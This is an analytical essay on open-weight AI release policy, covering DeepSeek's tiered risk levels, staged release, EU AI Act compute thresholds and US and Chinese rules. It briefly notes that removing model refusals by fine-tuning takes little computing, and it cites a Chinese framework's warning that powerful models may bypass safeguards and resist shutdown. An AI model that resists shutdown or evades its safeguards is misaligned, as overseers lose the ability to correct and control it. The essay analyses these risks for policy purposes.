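The width matters because models tend to become more capable after release. In the example above, suppose experts set the red line for cyberattacks at 90, 13 points above the model's score of 77. If the test could be off by 4 points, and later fine-tuning and better tools might add 10, a model that looked safe at release could reach 91 within a year. Another team might expect later improvements to add only 5 points and approve the same model.

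刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's position has already changed once. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. The position could change again, because DeepSeek will review its risk management policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

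Commercial pressure can also favour keeping weights private. If DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, any host can serve the model and compete on price, whereas customers have to pay DeepSeek if it keeps them private. The company could therefore make money by calling a model too dangerous to publish, and outsiders would find that judgement as hard to check as a judgement that the model was safe to publish.

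Still, the policy is a considerable improvement in disclosure. In December 2025 the newsletter Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model did not mention any safety tests before release. An unnamed source had told the South China Morning Post that the company did run such tests internally (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*, 2025). If DeepSeek follows its new policy, its next model card will disclose whether it ran them.

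### As the comparison models improve

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in January that matches the best closed model at hacking, but keeps the weights private because it can't show a safety margin. If closed models have surpassed it by June, the same model drops to L2 and no longer needs a documented margin.

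An L2 model still has to go through a red-line analysis, so the loophole is smaller than it seems. If DeepSeek sets the red line by the harm a model could do, the line won't move as competitors' models improve.

The greater weakness is at L1. If Z.ai publishes a model that hacks better than DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment. Unless that assessment includes a red-line check, DeepSeek could publish a model that crosses the line because another developer crossed it first. The extra harm might be small, since attackers already have the stronger model. But the most permissive developer would in effect set the standard for everyone else, as also happens when decisions are based on marginal risk. Applying the red-line analysis at every level would fix this within DeepSeek, but it would require more work on models that are mostly harmless.

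The comparison with closed models probably errs towards caution. DeepSeek compares its models with the closed models people can reach through an API, which often refuse hacking tasks. Some developers also keep their strongest hacking abilities for selected customers. Both practices lower the closed models' scores, so a DeepSeek model would reach L3 sooner.

### Releasing in stages

DeepSeek only has to consider a staged release, and only at L2. Staged release is a main part of Thinking Machines Lab's plan for powerful models. A developer could begin with a monitored API, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and give vetted defenders access so they can prepare. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports and use what it learned to decide on the next. Thinking Machines Lab wants the stages to be quick, because defenders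 learn little of use from a model that others have already surpassed.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February, followed by larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two researchers at Brown University had published a replica. A staged release delays access only until someone else releases a comparable model, which in 2026 might take a few months.

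Through monitored access, a developer can see which dangerous requests people make, which jailbreaks work, and whether defenders find the model useful enough to justify the risk. Hosted fine-tuning is particularly informative because the developer sees both the customer's examples and how they affect the model's refusals. If harmless training on customer-service letters keeps weakening those refusals, the developer will know before it releases the weights and the same thing happens on thousands of private machines.

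The monitored version's record is a worse guide to rare, serious misuse. Suppose 10,000 people use that version and none of them does anything seriously harmful. If they were a random sample of future users, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 future users would do serious harm. Among a million users of the open version, that still allows for up to about 300 people who would.

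The trial's users also wouldn't be a random sample, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and wait until the weights can be downloaded. The trial also can't show what people will do with tools that don't exist yet. ARTEX, for example, didn't exist before July 2026.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also proposes tiers of openness. A developer would open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety allowed. The paper addresses its recommendations to evaluators, standard-setters and governments as well as developers, so a developer wouldn't be the only judge of whether it had demonstrated enough safety. That answers the main objection to DeepSeek's committee. But the scheme requires agreed standards and adequately staffed outside evaluators, and neither exists on the necessary scale.

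Moonshot tried to change the model instead of limiting who could use it. Its stated aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro was that the open weights shouldn't extend the frontier of hacking ability. Taken literally, this is a weaker standard than DeepSeek's, because any model less capable than the best in the world would meet it, including every model that DeepSeek would rate L2 and send to its committee. But it is easy to adopt, and a company can follow it without waiting for a monitored trial.

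### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act partly exempts open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose restrictions above a certain number of users. The MIT licence qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro might not, because it has conditions for large commercial users.

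The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale.

| Duty | Ordinary open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy | Required | Required |
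| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | Doesn't apply | Required |
| Track and report serious incidents | Doesn't apply | Required |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As in the earlier cost estimates, the number of operations is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold.

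So a developer that trains efficiently can keep a very capable model below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model for other reasons, including its abilities and number of users, but someone has to notice the model first. DeepSeek's method of comparing abilities directly would catch efficient models better.

A developer of an open model will also struggle to report incidents that involve private copies, because it has no access to the logs of those copies. The duty to report does give it a reason to run a contact address and follow the news.

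The Commission can demand documents from developers and test a model itself. That could let someone outside DeepSeek examine its margin analysis, if the model is on the EU market. As a last resort, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, the order would stop official downloads, but every existing copy would still work.

### People who modify a model

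Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and those duties cover only the modification. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts therefore doesn't have to document the original model.

The rule also leaves out almost everyone who removes safeguards, because it measures the computing used to change a model, and removing refusals takes very little. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold of a third of the original computing is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens, as in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take about 7.4 × 10²⁰, or roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold.

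A lower computing threshold would cover more people who strip safeguards, but it would also cover far more law firms that adapt models for their own work. A better rule might depend on what the change does. Anyone who publishes a derivative that answers nearly every dangerous request could have to meet some of a developer's duties, however little computing the change took. To enforce that, regulators would have to test derivatives and identify the people who upload them, many of whom are anonymous. In the meantime, other laws still apply to misuse. For example, breaking into a hospital's network is a crime regardless of which model the attacker used or who modified it.

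### American and Chinese rules

The United States does not generally require a federal licence to publish weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. In May 2025 it announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages companies to release open models.

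California has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers both open and closed models if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't let the state veto releases. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B falls below it.

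China's rules have mostly covered online services offered to the public inside the country, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In September 2026, China's standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI safety framework, warning that the most powerful models may bypass their safeguards and resist shutdown.

In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed draft restrictions on exports of AI hacking tools. Their effect on open weights would depend on whether a general-purpose model that can write exploits counts as a hacking tool, and whether posting a model file that people abroad can download counts as exporting it. If both do, Chinese developers would need permission to publish many of their best models, which would give the government a veto that the EU and US governments don't have. If general-purpose models don't count as hacking tools, the restrictions would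 barely affect open weights.

### Do defenders need open models?

More than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. Supporters argue that open models help research, competition, privacy and defence against attacks. Many of these supporters have a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the developers of closed models who disagree.

The strongest argument for releasing weights is that defenders need them, because it addresses the subject critics worry about most. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its investigators turned to open models because closed ones had blocked their work. A company can't wait several days during a break-in for an AI provider to decide whether it is a legitimate defender.

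However, the case shows only that the closed models' filters were badly suited to the job. Their developers could approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, giving selected defenders access about five months before the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with comparable exploit-building skills.

A large bank will probably be approved for vetted access, but a town council or a small hospital may not have anyone to fill in the application. Open weights reach these smaller defenders too, if they have staff who can use them. They also reach attackers, who need to find only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to patch them all. If a model can build exploits, a period of vetted access followed by release seems better for defenders than either immediate release or permanent secrecy.

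The other arguments support open weights in general more than they support publishing the most capable model. Researchers built AuditBench on Llama 3.3 70B, which was far from the frontier by 2026, and learned a lot from it, though they do need large models to study some faults that don't appear in small ones. A hospital that wants to keep its patient records private can usually do its work with a model six months behind the frontier. The argument from competition does apply to the most capable models, because closed developers can charge more if only they may offer the best models, and a delay of even a few months protects their prices.

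### Testing the case against openness

Critics' main argument is that nobody can undo a release. Transformer gives the example of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its hosts eventually took it down after people found it could generate child sexual abuse material, but it still circulates widely.

This argument is correct, but it doesn't imply that developers should keep every model private, because releasing a harmless model does no harm even if the release is irreversible. Transformer itself said DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not dangerous, but objected that the company had given no sign of having checked.

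Because a release can't be undone, there is reason to delay it when waiting might reveal a serious problem. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $10 million a month, so a three-month trial beforehand costs $30 million. If there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, and the trial would catch it half the time, the trial has a 0.5% chance of preventing the harm. It is then worth its cost only if the harm would exceed $6 billion. The harm from a model that makes fraud slightly easier might not reach that figure. The harm from one that could help somebody start an epidemic would far exceed it, so even a small chance of preventing it would justify a long delay. The trial is worth less if another company is about to publish a similar model, because it would then prevent much less harm.

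Critics also argue that misuse of open models goes unseen. A year ago this argument rested largely on prediction, and Transformer acknowledged few examples of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm. The Vapor Panda attacks, which relied mostly on a DeepSeek model, are a much better example. But the group may have used a hosted service, so the attacks support stricter controls by hosting services as much as they support keeping weights closed.

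The developer of a hosted model can notice suspicious questions about biological weapons and report the account, as Anthropic has done. If an attacker runs a private copy, the developer can't see the questions, and the first sign might be an outbreak. Supporters of openness can reply that an attacker also needs other things, which laboratories and DNA suppliers can watch for. That is a better reason to strengthen those checks than to publish a model that leaves them as the only safeguards.
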